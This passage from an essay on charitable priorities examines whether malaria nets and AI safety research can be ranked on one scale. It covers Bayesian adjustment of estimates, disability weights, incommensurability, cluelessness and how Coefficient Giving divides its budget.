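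The donors may also disagree about something that isn't in the formula. One example is contractualism, the view that morality is about what we can justify to each person our actions affect. Rethink Priorities argues that this view favours the most reliable health programmes over work on existential risk, even if the latter has a higher expected value. A contractualist could therefore accept all of the AI donor's inputs and still buy nets, and changing the inputs one at a time would never reveal why.

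A quiz's answer options can also hide a disagreement. The Donor Compass quiz asks how much animals matter. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement pointed out that the lowest answer gave animals no value, while the next valued a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. The commenter thought a millionth was reasonable, since a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons. Davis replied that the quiz was a simplification and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. In the quiz, someone who gives shrimps a very small weight may choose "Only humans matter" and seem to agree with someone who gives them none, although the difference could matter a great deal when a grant affects billions of shrimps.

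## What the common scale leaves out

### The quality of the evidence

Analysts express the results of malaria nets and AI safety research in the same unit, so a donor who sees only the two numbers can't tell which came from trials and which from a guess.

Holden Karnofsky objected to relying on such numbers in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose a passer-by could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they follow the higher estimate, they let the child drown. Karnofsky thought this way of choosing was wrong because it ignores how good the evidence is and gives charities no reason to publish details that might reveal poor results.

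He found a better method on BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review therefore scored about 3.8, and one with a hundred scored about 4.9.

A donor can treat charities the same way by starting with a prior, meaning what they would expect of a charity before seeing any estimate for it. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for Karnofsky. It assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each then gets a weight of one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

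final estimate = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose a donor expects a charity to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst reports one that does 1,000 units. If the analyst's error has a standard deviation of 10, the final estimate is

(1 ÷ 1 + 1,000 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 100) = 11 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 10.9

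If the error has a standard deviation of 1,000, the analyst's figure gets a millionth of the prior's weight. The final estimate is about 1.001, so the donor should treat the charity as typical.

Karnofsky also considered estimates whose error grows with their size. If the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with an error of X shrinks to X ÷ (X² + 1). That is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for 10, and about 0.001 for 1,000. GiveWell noted in a follow-up that, beyond a certain point, raising the initial estimate lowers the final estimate.

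Karnofsky applied his formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an enormous number of people. Someone who gives the threat only a 0.01% chance of being real may feel very cautious, but the stranger can cancel out that discount by naming a number 10,000 times larger. Under the formula, the larger threat deserves less attention.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), also doubted that anyone understands AI risk well enough to tell whether a charity cuts the odds of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a far smaller number. The post argues in reply that people worried about AI seldom rely on such tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for $1 billion of spending, 1 in 100,000, is far larger, but it is still a guess.

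### How much depends on the prior

The main reply to Karnofsky is that a normal prior has thin tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. Under the prior in the example, a given charity has about a 1 in 10²³ chance of doing more than 11 units of good. Yet GiveWell's best guess is that its nets in the DRC do 16 times as much good as cash. A donor who used this prior and counted cash as 1 unit would have to dismiss almost any evidence for that estimate.

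The result of 10.9 is also odd because it fits neither the analyst's evidence nor the prior. The analyst's error is only about 10, so the analyst's evidence puts the true value near 1,000, while the prior puts it near 1. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-$t$ Linear Regression Model* (2020) calls this a conflict. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of research on such cases and reports that models with fatter tails typically favour one source over the other instead of producing a compromise.

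For example, the donor could replace the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails, centred on 1 and with a scale of 1. The estimate of 1,000 with an error of 10 then stays at almost 1,000, but the same estimate with an error of 1,000 still shrinks to about 2. A fat-tailed prior therefore barely shrinks a surprising estimate if the evidence for it is good.

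For AI safety, it makes more sense to describe the error as a factor, since an estimate might be 100 times too high or too low. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, therefore applied the formula to the logarithms of the estimates. On a scale where cash given to poor families counts as 1, he put nets at 11 and existential risk work at 10⁴⁰. He took the typical error to be a factor of 2 for nets and 100 for existential risk work.

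Suppose about two-thirds of charities fall within a factor of three of cash, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale of powers of ten. The exponent of 40 then shrinks to 40 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.35, which gives an estimate of 10²·³⁵, or about 225. The table also applies Dickens's method to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate that AI safety is 4,000 times as good as nets, or about 44,000 on Dickens's scale.

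| Two-thirds of charities are within | Nets, first estimated at 11 | AI safety, first estimated at 44,000 | Existential risk work, first estimated at 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 of cash | 5.8 | 1.9 | 225 |
| A factor of 10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 100 million |
| A factor of 32 | 10.0 | 47 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

With the restricted estimate, nets rank above AI safety if the prior is narrow and below it if the prior is wide. With the 10⁴⁰ estimate, existential risk work ranks first in every row, so even a severe adjustment doesn't always prevent an enormous estimate from determining the ranking.

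Dickens also tried a Pareto distribution, which has fatter tails than any of these priors. One version reduced an estimate of 10⁴⁰ only to about 3 × 10³⁴. He preferred the narrowest prior in the table, partly because a Pareto prior implied that $1 for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion in cash for the poor, which he found implausible. He acknowledged that choosing a prior for its reasonable results is somewhat circular. Carl Shulman commented that a donor should spread their belief over several shapes of prior and update the weights in response to evidence. But if a donor averages the results with a 10% weight on that Pareto prior, existential risk work still scores about 3 × 10³³.

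So the adjustment can't settle whether nets or AI safety is better. But Karnofsky is right about the more modest point that two equally high estimates deserve different treatment if one has much better evidence behind it. Rethink Priorities' model only partly accounts for this. Some of its worldviews discount extreme outcomes, but it gives two funds with identical ranges of outcomes the same score, even if one range came from trials and the other from guesses.

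### Who benefits and who owes

The common scale counts an expected life the same regardless of who the person is, who pays and who caused the danger. Several critics took up this kind of omission in 2015, when the American magazine *Boston Review* published an essay on effective altruism by the philosopher Peter Singer. HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015) lists eleven respondents, including the political theorist Iason Gabriel. According to *Forum Response* (2020), a blog summary, Gabriel argued that effective altruists neglect justice, liberty and democracy. He added that they can increase inequality among the poor, since the very poorest often live in remote places where help costs more to deliver.

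An analyst can address the last of these problems with a weight. If saving a child in a remote village costs three times as much as saving one elsewhere, a donor who gives that child more than three times the weight will pay for it. Cross-cause models already weight income gains in a similar way by counting doublings. An extra $365 a year doubles the income of someone living on $1 a day, but raises the income of someone living on $100 a day by only 1%, or about a seventieth of a doubling. Priority for the worst off is a matter of degree, so a number can express it, provided the analyst finds out who receives the help.

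Consent is harder to include. The economist Angus Deaton complained in the forum that nobody asks the poor whether they want to take part in aid programmes. Singer replied that nobody has to accept a cash grant, and that most of the recommended health charities don't force a choice between people's welfare and their wishes. That answer is reasonable for nets, which a family can refuse, but people can't individually refuse the effects of an AI policy, and an estimate of expected lives saved doesn't record whether they agreed to the policy.

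Responsibility is even harder to put on a common scale, because people have obligations to particular people. Suppose a factory has poisoned a village's water, and its owner can save 10 villagers by spending $1 million on a clean-up. Health charities could save 200 people with the same money. The common scale ranks the charities higher, but most people would say that the owner has to clean up the water first and can give to charity afterwards. In the same way, an AI developer that endangers the public may owe it safety work, even if malaria nets would save more lives per dollar. A foundation that has endangered nobody has no such obligation, but the common scale gives the same grant the same score whichever of them funds it.

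Matt Wage, a former student of Singer's, took a job in finance so that he could give more away. In the forum, Catherine Tumber accused him of adding to the suffering of the world's poor through his work. Singer answered that she should explain how she knew that. Evidence of harm matters, but it doesn't settle what Wage would owe. If his job did injure people, a larger benefit to somebody else wouldn't compensate them.

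### The disability critique of the DALY

Suppose two people need the same life-saving treatment, and each would live another 40 years with it. One of them also has a spinal injury, with an illustrative disability weight of 0.3. Saving the person without the injury averts 40 DALYs. Saving the other also prevents 40 years of lost life, but an analyst may subtract 40 × 0.3 = 12 DALYs because that person will live those years with a disability, which leaves 28. By this count, a hospital with a limited budget would do better to save ten people without the injury (400 DALYs) than fourteen people with it (392).

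Disability advocates object that a disabling injury doesn't weaken anyone's claim to be saved. They also object that researchers have set disability weights by asking health professionals and members of the public to compare conditions that most of them have never had. Many disabled people rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect. Some of the loss also comes from stairs and employers' prejudice, but attaching a weight to the injury makes all of it seem to come from the body.

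Defenders of the DALY reply that it measures lost health, not a person's worth. Without disability weights, planners would again overlook conditions such as depression. Disease-burden studies also count deaths at the same age equally, whatever the person's previous health. An analyst could follow that practice and credit each treatment with averting 40 DALYs.

But giving equal credit for saving each life creates a different problem. If doctors save the injured person and immediately cure the injury, they get credit for 40 + 12 = 52 DALYs. They get only 40 for saving the other patient, although both patients now have 40 healthy years ahead of them. The analyst can't give equal credit for saving each life, extra credit for the cure, and the same total for the same result.

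Governments have sometimes refused to base decisions on such a scale. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon had ranked treatments partly by surveys about the quality of life with various symptoms and disabilities. Federal officials concluded that using these surveys would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. They objected to any use of the survey judgements, rather than asking for a higher weight for disabled patients, and Oregon had to revise its method.

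### Whether a weight can stand for a right

A modeller could still try to enter a right as a weight. Suppose a donor decides that overriding a community's refusal is as bad as 1,000 deaths. A programme that overrides a refusal would then fail if it saved 900 people and pass if it saved 1,100. But people who claim a right usually mean that others can't override it just because the benefit is a little larger. Raising the weight to a million deaths only raises the number of lives the programme must save to pass. In a model where the AI fund scores more than 10³⁰, the weight would have to be enormous to make any difference.

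Giving rights violations an infinite weight doesn't work either. Nearly every grant has some small chance of leading to one, so these grants would all score minus infinity, and the donor couldn't rank them.

The donor can do better by rejecting grants that violate rights before ranking the rest by score. They still have to decide how likely a violation must be to rule out a grant. Some people think that saving enough lives can justify violating a right. A large finite weight on rights may describe their view quite well, but it misrepresents people who think no number of lives could justify the violation.

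### What private money does to public institutions

The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different concern in the Boston Review forum. He compared philanthropists who provide health care with vigilantes who fight crime. People may welcome the vigilantes at first, but then start to ask why they should pay for police. He argued that when private groups take over services that people expect from the state, it may become harder to build trust in the state and to develop its capacity in other areas. Citizens also have less reason to take part in politics and keep watch on the government. He thought the danger was greatest where relations between state and society were already strained, such as in Pakistan, Nigeria and Haiti.

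GiveWell funds malaria medicine in Nigeria. It adjusts for what other funders would have done, but that adjustment covers only money, not trust or capacity. Suppose $100 million spent on bed nets saves 20,000 people but also delays a public health service that would have saved 2,000 people a year. The donor would do more harm than good if the delay lasted more than ten years. Acemoglu gave no evidence of an effect that large, and a programme that works through public clinics might strengthen them instead. His argument gives donors a reason to look for the effect, but it doesn't show that nets do harm.

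He also argued that groups such as Amnesty International may matter more for poverty than their measurable results suggest, because economic growth may depend on better political institutions. Singer replied that effective altruists would support large-scale reform if its expected value was higher, and that proof of a better strategy could not refute effective altruism because its followers would adopt that strategy. In *The Slippery Utilitarian*, Kuhn criticises this reply as a rhetorical move. Singer's answer protects the principle of doing the most good, but donors follow actual estimates, which may leave out reform because nobody knows how to measure it.

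*Philanthropy by the Numbers* (Horvath 2024) provides some evidence that this happens. It describes how American foundations came to demand measurable results. The Rockefeller Foundation announced in 2006 that it would require them within three to five years. Horvath reports that political advocacy and community building tended to lose out, as researchers have often found when funders impose evaluation. He also complicates Acemoglu's story, because the US government had already shifted much of the burden of public services onto nonprofits. Private provision can therefore be a response to a retreating state as well as a cause of the retreat.

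Acemoglu wrote about health care. The counterpart in AI governance would be a government that depended on foundations to pay for technical advice, staff training and tests of AI systems. Its officials would have less reason to build their own expertise. If the foundations then changed their priorities, the government might be unable to check what developers told it about safety.

Governments have run health services for generations, but public oversight of advanced AI is new. Private money may help create that oversight if public agencies later hire the experts and take over the tests it funds. Another difference is that AI developers cause the risk and have money of their own. If a foundation pays for safety research that a developer would otherwise have to fund, it saves the developer money and may weaken the case for making developers pay. A grantmaker can at least ask who would do the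 work if the grant ended.

Modellers could include such effects if they could estimate them. Rethink Priorities says it is hard to model how one funder's choices affect another's, because there is little data on what each would otherwise have done. Its staff try to limit the problem by choosing funds that stay in touch with others in their field, but they accept that this doesn't cover people outside that field.

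### What the Cross-Cause Fund omits

Rethink Priorities excludes some kinds of giving from the Cross-Cause Fund for practical reasons. As an American public charity, it can't legally support or oppose candidates for office, so the fund gives nothing to political campaigns. Because this exclusion isn't based on an estimate of how much good campaign donations do, the fund's split can't be used to judge whether electing a particular legislator would do more for AI safety than any research grant.

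The fund also needs usable data on costs and effects, and it includes only areas its staff know well enough to judge. It does not yet cover climate change or the protection of democracy. The staff are considering both, but for democracy they first have to find out what the law allows. They left out many other strong funds because they lacked time to assess them, and they warn donors not to treat a fund's absence as a low rating.

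Better data wouldn't necessarily capture everything that matters about a programme. Horvath describes how the Roberts Enterprise Development Fund, a funder in California, valued a charity that trained a recovering addict for work. The fund's analysts counted $12,277 saved on public assistance and $1,880 in extra tax. Both figures are gains to the government, and neither measures what the job meant to the person who got it. Another analyst could add an estimate of that, so the omission comes from the choice of inputs, not from the common unit.

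A deeper problem is that the model doesn't fit every moral theory. Its makers hope to add virtue ethics, which asks what a good person would do, and the capabilities approach, which asks what people are able to do and be. But the model has to combine each option's effects on many people into a single number. They say this suits consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results. For other theories, the model uses proxies that imitate their recommendations without following their reasoning.

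Some of these theories can't fit any scale that gives each option one fixed number. For example, some philosophers think that many smaller harms can outweigh a death, but only if each of them is serious enough to compare with a death. Someone with this view might make three judgements:

- Saving 1,000 people from losing a leg is better than saving one life.
- Saving a million people from a broken wrist is better than saving the 1,000 legs.
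- Saving one life is better than saving any number of people from a broken wrist.

To match the first two judgements, the wrists would have to score above the legs, and the legs above the life. The wrists would then score above the life, which contradicts the third judgement. A critic may take this as a reason to reject the view, and its defenders may say that the right choice depends on which options are available. But better data would not let an analyst express all three judgements with one fixed score for each option. A proxy can still reproduce the theory's answer for a particular pair of grants, but the makers would have to check that answer again whenever they added a fund.

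## Objections in principle to a common scale, and the use of separate budgets

Better data would not satisfy every critic of the common scale. Some donors refuse to rank malaria nets against AI safety at all. When they say "you can't compare them", they may mean that no true ranking exists, because neither grant is better and they aren't equally good either. They may mean that one grant is better but nobody can know which. Or they may mean that ranking them is wrong in itself, even for someone who could do it correctly.

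A donor can hold any of these views without the others. New evidence might help a donor who doesn't know which grant is better. It won't help if there is no fact about which is better, and it doesn't address an objection to ranking the grants at all.

### When neither grant is better

In the 1980s, the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is better than only one of them. Ruth Chang and other philosophers have since developed this test into the small-improvement argument.

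Take two grants of $10 million each. At $5,000 per life, the health grant saves 2,000 children. Suppose the donor also knows exactly what the AI grant does: it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 4.1 million, which is 2,000 expected lives among people now alive. The argument then has four steps:

1. The donor thinks hard and judges that neither grant is better.
2. A slightly improved health grant saves 2,001 children for the same money, so it is better than the original health grant.
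3. The donor judges that the improved health grant still isn't better than the AI grant.
4. If the original grants had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other. So they weren't equally good.

If the donor is right, no model can score these grants correctly. Any two scores are either equal or unequal, and neither result fits.

The argument depends on the third step. A donor who cares only about expected lives will reject it, because saving 2,001 lives is better than saving 2,000. To accept it, a donor has to think that rescuing 2,000 children and slightly improving humanity's chance of survival are different kinds of good, so that rescuing one more child doesn't make the rescue the better choice.

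Sceptics have another explanation for the third step. People often overlook a small improvement when they are unsure how two options compare. The example removes doubts about the facts, but the donor may still be unsure about values, so a true ranking could exist without the donor knowing it. The philosopher John Broome argues that such cases are often vague. "Better than" may have a blurred boundary, as "bald" does, leaving no definite answer to whether the AI grant is better. Broome's view also leaves the donor without a single correct exchange rate.

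Raz concluded that reason doesn't settle choices between incomparable options and that people may take either one. Chang thinks a donor can still compare an AI grant with a health grant. The health grant is clearly better than a useless AI grant, such as one that pays for a conference nobody attends. The useless grant could be improved in small steps until it became the real AI grant. Chang doubts that any one small step could make comparison impossible, so she concludes that the real grants are comparable too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she says they must stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par".

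On either view, the donor may still be able to rank grants that are far enough apart. If the improved health grant saved 200,000 children instead of 2,001, many people who accept the argument would call it better than the AI grant. Suppose a donor considers AI safety better than health if it saves more than ten times as many expected lives, worse if it saves less than a tenth as many, and neither better nor worse in between. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, AI safety does a third as much good as nets if only living people count, which is within the range where the donor ranks neither higher. On their restricted estimate of future people, it does 4,000 times as much good, which is far outside that range. So even with this limited kind of incommensurability, the donor would rank AI safety higher if the estimate of future people were large enough.

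Critics also object that a donor who can't rank every pair of grants can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose the donor plans to make the health grant that saves 2,001 children, switches to the AI grant, and later switches to the health grant that saves 2,000. Neither switch is to a grant they consider worse than the one they gave up, yet they end up saving one fewer child than planned, with no gain in return. The donor can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing the last switch. A foundation that reviews its budget every year would need such a rule.

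### When nobody can know which grant is better

Most of a grant's effects may come long after anyone has stopped measuring them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman illustrated the problem with an imaginary bandit who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that if consequences determine whether an act is right, we have almost no idea which of our acts are right.

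Hilary Greaves replied in a 2016 paper that many cases like this are harmless. Helping a stranger across a road may change who is born centuries later, but it is no more likely to produce a tyrant than to prevent one, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. She was more worried by what she called complex cluelessness, in which people have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and can't see how to weigh them.

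Bed nets and AI safety both seem to be such cases. A child who survives malaria may have children, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population may strain a country's schools or enrich its economy. AI safety research may prevent a catastrophe, or it may make AI easier to sell and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

Suppose a donor thinks the later effects of saving one child could be anywhere from three lives lost to three lives gained. Counting the children themselves, a $10 million health grant that saves 2,000 children then does between 4,000 lives' worth of harm and 8,000 lives' worth of good. Suppose the AI grant's range is from 5,000 lives' worth of harm to 9,000 of good. Both ranges have a midpoint of 2,000 lives' worth of good, so a donor who uses midpoints will call the grants equal. But the donor may have no more reason to use the midpoint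 than any other number in the range. Some philosophers think it is rational to keep the whole range and accept that neither grant ranks above the other. Others think a rational person must settle on one probability for each outcome, even without much evidence, and the grants can then be compared on the common scale as usual.

If the donor leaves the ranges as they are, saving one more child will not break the tie. Cluelessness can therefore look the same as incommensurability under Raz's test. To tell them apart, the donor has to ask whether knowing all the consequences would settle the choice.

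Cluelessness by itself favours neither cause. Some donors respond by counting only effects that researchers can measure, which favours bed nets, but ignoring the other effects doesn't make them cancel out. Greaves has shown sympathy for the opposite response, funding work aimed directly at the far future, because its intended effects may be large enough to outweigh its side effects. This supports funding AI safety research only if the donor is reasonably sure that the research reduces the risk.

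### When ranking is the wrong

Espeland studied a conflict of this kind before she and Stevens wrote about commensuration. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams in the western states, wanted for decades to build the Orme Dam near Phoenix, Arizona. The reservoir would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, the home of a few hundred Yavapai. The government offered them money and other land, but in 1976 they voted against selling by more than two to one.

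In *The Struggle for Water* (1998), Espeland writes that the Yavapai refused to sell their land because they saw it as part of who they were, not because they wanted a higher price. Some compared selling it to selling their mother. Meanwhile, younger planners at the agency had built a formal method for comparing the dam with other plans, which scored each plan on many factors, including the harm to the Yavapai. In Espeland's account, this method helped to defeat the dam because it made the older engineers' favourite project compete with alternatives. The government dropped the dam in 1981.

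The Yavapai got the result they wanted, but the method still misrepresented their reasons. Any score for their loss, however large, implies that enough water and flood protection could outweigh it, which they denied.

Raz had described the same structure in friendship. Refusing to give up a friend for money is part of what friendship is, so someone who would accept the right sum isn't a friend at all, rather than a friend who values friendship less than other people do. This can hold even if all outcomes can be ranked. A person may believe that a large enough sum would do more good than the friendship does, and still think it wrong to treat the friend as something with a price.

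The Yavapai case is a weak objection to a donor ranking grants. The agency wanted to take something that belonged to the Yavapai, while a donor who turns down a proposal for bed nets takes nothing from the families who would have slept under them. The case applies more directly to a government that imposes an AI policy on a community and treats the community's refusal as one drawback among others.

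The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues tested how people react to such exchanges in experiments published in 2000. In one, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. Some read that he could either pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. Others read that he had one liver available for transplant and could save either Johnny or another sick boy. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

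Participants thought better of Robert if he took a long time to choose which of two boys to save, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and money, even if he finally saved Johnny. They thought it was wrong even to consider the exchange seriously. Participants who read about the choice between Johnny and money also became more willing to help a campaign for organ donation, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to restore their sense of being moral. Tetlock calls exchanging something sacred for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic one.

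By this classification, comparing lives saved by bed nets with lives saved by AI safety work is a tragic trade-off, so people may accept it more readily than a dollar value for a life. This is an inference, because the participants judged a hospital administrator, not a grantmaker. The experiments also measure people's disapproval, which may be mistaken. A hospital that never weighed the cost of a transplant against doctors' salaries would soon be unable to pay its doctors, and other patients would die.

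### The exchange rate implied by a split

Defenders of the common scale reply to all three objections that a donor still has to divide a budget, and that the division seems to imply an exchange rate even if no one has written it down.

Take a donor who wants to save as many expected lives as possible and counts only people now alive. This donor should move money towards whichever cause does more with the next dollar, and stop when the last dollar to each cause does the same amount of good. If health saves a life for $5,000 at that point, the last $5,000 of AI safety work must also save one expected life. That means lowering the probability of extinction by

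1 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000012, or about 1.2 in 10 billion.

This is the earlier break-even point of 0.0024 percentage points for $1 billion, scaled down to a much smaller sum. The earlier figure was a target that the research had to reach, whereas this one is something the donor must already believe if their budget makes sense. The split commits them to an estimate of how much AI research reduces the risk, even if they claim to have no idea.

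The rate can't be inferred from the sizes of the two budgets alone. Suppose the donor gives 70% to health and 30% to AI safety. If each doubling of a budget adds a fixed amount of good, that split is best for someone who thinks doubling the health budget does 7/3 as much good as doubling the AI budget. If returns fall faster or slower than this, the same split implies something else. A donor who gives everything to health shows only that they think the last dollar there does at least as much good as the first dollar would do for AI safety.

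The whole inference also assumes that the donor is maximising one value. Suppose instead that a foundation treats health and AI safety as two parties, with 60% and 40% of the say, and divides $100 million between them by Nash bargaining. Returns don't diminish, and neither side gets anything without an agreement. If health receives h million dollars, and each million saves H lives through health or K expected lives through AI safety, the best split makes this product as large as possible:

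(H × h)^0.6 × (K × (100 − h))^0.4

The answer is h = 60 for any positive values of H and K, since the scale of each side's gains doesn't affect a Nash bargain. AI safety therefore gets $40 million whether it saves an expected life for $50 or for $5 million. An observer who assumed the foundation was maximising expected lives would conclude that AI safety saves a life for $5,000, the same as health. That estimate would be 100 times too high in the first case and 1,000 times too low in the second.

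Duty can also lead people to divide their money in ways that don't reflect how much good they think each payment does. Someone who repays $500 they owe a neighbour and gives $500 to a malaria charity has not judged that the two payments do equal good at the margin.

The exchange rate implied by a foundation's separate budgets wouldn't describe a judgement that anybody had made. An economist could calculate it by dividing the effect of the last dollar in one budget by the effect of the last dollar in the other, but the result would change whenever AI research became more effective, even if the foundation's split stayed the same. The argument that every split implies an exchange rate does succeed against donors who can't say how they chose their split. A donor who isn't maximising one value needs some other rule for dividing the money, and should be able to explain it.

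### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set out such a rule in Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. Under worldview diversification, a funder gives substantial money to each worldview it finds highly plausible.

Karnofsky began with the case against separate budgets. At the time, GiveWell estimated that mosquito nets saved a year of life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, the campaigns provide the equivalent of one year of hen life for every cent spent. They would then be 10,000 times as good as nets to anyone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's, and worthless to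 anyone who gives hens no value. The two causes would come out about equal only if the true value of a hen's year relative to a human's fell in a very narrow range. A funder that wants to do the most good might therefore put all its money into the cause it thinks is best, since a foundation doesn't go bankrupt if its grants achieve nothing.

His main reply was that returns diminish. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, it does 5 under the best one. Splitting the budget equally among all ten then does 9 + 5 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best one does 2 × 5 = 10.

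The same arithmetic shows when the argument fails. If the best worldview is k times as good as the others, spreading produces 9 + k units and concentrating produces 2k, so concentrating does more good once k is above 9. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably make the argument fail, but he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable once he had allowed for doubts about the calculations. Someone who believes that AI safety is 4,000 times as good as nets can't use this argument to justify funding nets.

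Karnofsky also gave an argument that doesn't need a common unit. Suppose people with different values make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others will support everyone's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish. On his guess about returns, a rich person who kept only a tenth of the money for their own favourite cause would still achieve half as much there as if they had kept it all. If someone else became rich instead, that same person would gain a great deal from the agreement. This resembles the bargaining example, since the split comes from an agreement and not from adding up values.

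His remaining reasons were practical. A foundation with staff in several fields can shift direction more easily when its views change. It can also advise more kinds of donors and use lessons from one field in another.

### How the reasons changed

In a later update, Open Philanthropy narrowed the choice to three worldviews. On the "long-termist" view, a grant's value depends on its effect on civilisation's long-run prospects. The other two focus on nearer-term effects, either on humans alone or on both humans and animals. The foundation expected to replace its single benchmark for all grants with separate "buckets" of capital, each with its own standard for what to fund.

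The foundation argued that averaging over moral views has the weakness already seen with changes of base unit: the answer depends on which unit stays fixed. It worked this out for chickens and thought that a similar problem affected future people. Suppose a donor has 90% credence in a view that counts only people now alive, so that preventing extinction is worth 8.2 billion lives, and 10% credence in a view that also counts 10¹⁴ future people. If saving one living person has the same value under both views, preventing extinction is worth about 10 trillion lives on average. If preventing extinction has the same value under both views instead, saving one person is worth 1/8.2 billion of that value on the first view and almost nothing on the second. Preventing extinction is then worth only about 9.1 billion times the average value of saving one person.

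Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. On that assumption, spending the money on AI safety saves the equivalent of 100 million lives using the larger figure and 91,000 using the smaller one. Health charities would save 200,000 lives for the same money, so the ranking reverses between the two calculations, even though the donor's moral credences and the facts are the same in both.

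Open Philanthropy also objected that averaging assumes some supporters of near-term giving are wrong. They favour it because they distrust speculative calculations about the far future, but averaging uses such a calculation to weigh their distrust.

The foundation was also reluctant to miss exceptional opportunities. In its example, work to free hens from cages does as much good per dollar as improving five human life-years, while ordinary health grants improve one life-year for $500. A treatment is then discovered that would improve 2 million life-years for $1 million. At two life-years per dollar, it is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual health grant but less cost-effective than the work on hens. The foundation found it intuitive that it should fund the treatment anyway.

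An equal division between worldviews would solve several of these problems, but the update called that approach "blunt and unprincipled". It favored considering how credible each worldview was and what deals the worldviews might strike if they were people, such as giving more money to whichever had unusually good opportunities at the time. The expected recommendation was at least 50% of all available capital for the long-termist buckets and about 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that doesn't rest on exotic claims. GiveWell's recommendations would probably fill the straightforward charity bucket. Part of the reason for this bucket was that staff at a foundation that makes only ambitious and speculative grants have few chances to notice that they are fooling themselves.

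The current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Karnofsky had put expected value first and mentioned incommensurability as a complication. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify, and uses diminishing returns as a secondary argument for people who believe in a common scale. It rejects using the value of saving a life today as a common unit because it thinks the worldviews differ on what kind of thing matters as well as how much.

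Coefficient Giving divides money mainly by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. This split does not imply an exchange rate between lives saved by bed nets and lives saved by AI safety work. Coefficient Giving admits that its view of incommensurability is controversial and that it has no precise formula for the split.

Coefficient Giving's practice is more mixed than this suggests. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it has tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar spent "within and sometimes across cause areas". Doing so across causes requires a common measure, which implies an exchange rate between them.

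### How large funders divide the money now

Coefficient Giving openly uses a common scale within health. In July 2026 it lowered its standard for health and wellbeing grants, so a health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for $100, rather than about $50 as before. It also tries to keep this standard level with GiveWell's.

Even that comparison takes a lot of judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers from the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's method rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell's method did. Many of those grants were for policy work and research, where success is harder to predict. Coefficient Giving gave both sides' views equal weight and adopted a "fudge factor"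 of 1.6 to translate between their units. The two organisations share much of their approach and still differed threefold on these grants, so a conversion between nets and AI policy is likely to be much less certain.

In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over the two years. With the $1 billion for 2026, these health commitments total $4.5 billion over three years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion to all causes in 2025.

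Coefficient Giving did not publish a matching total for catastrophic risks in these announcements. According to the CEO's letter, grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is at most about 16% of the year's giving, but it excludes AI policy, biosecurity and other work on catastrophic risks. The CEO also warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations that could use much more money later.

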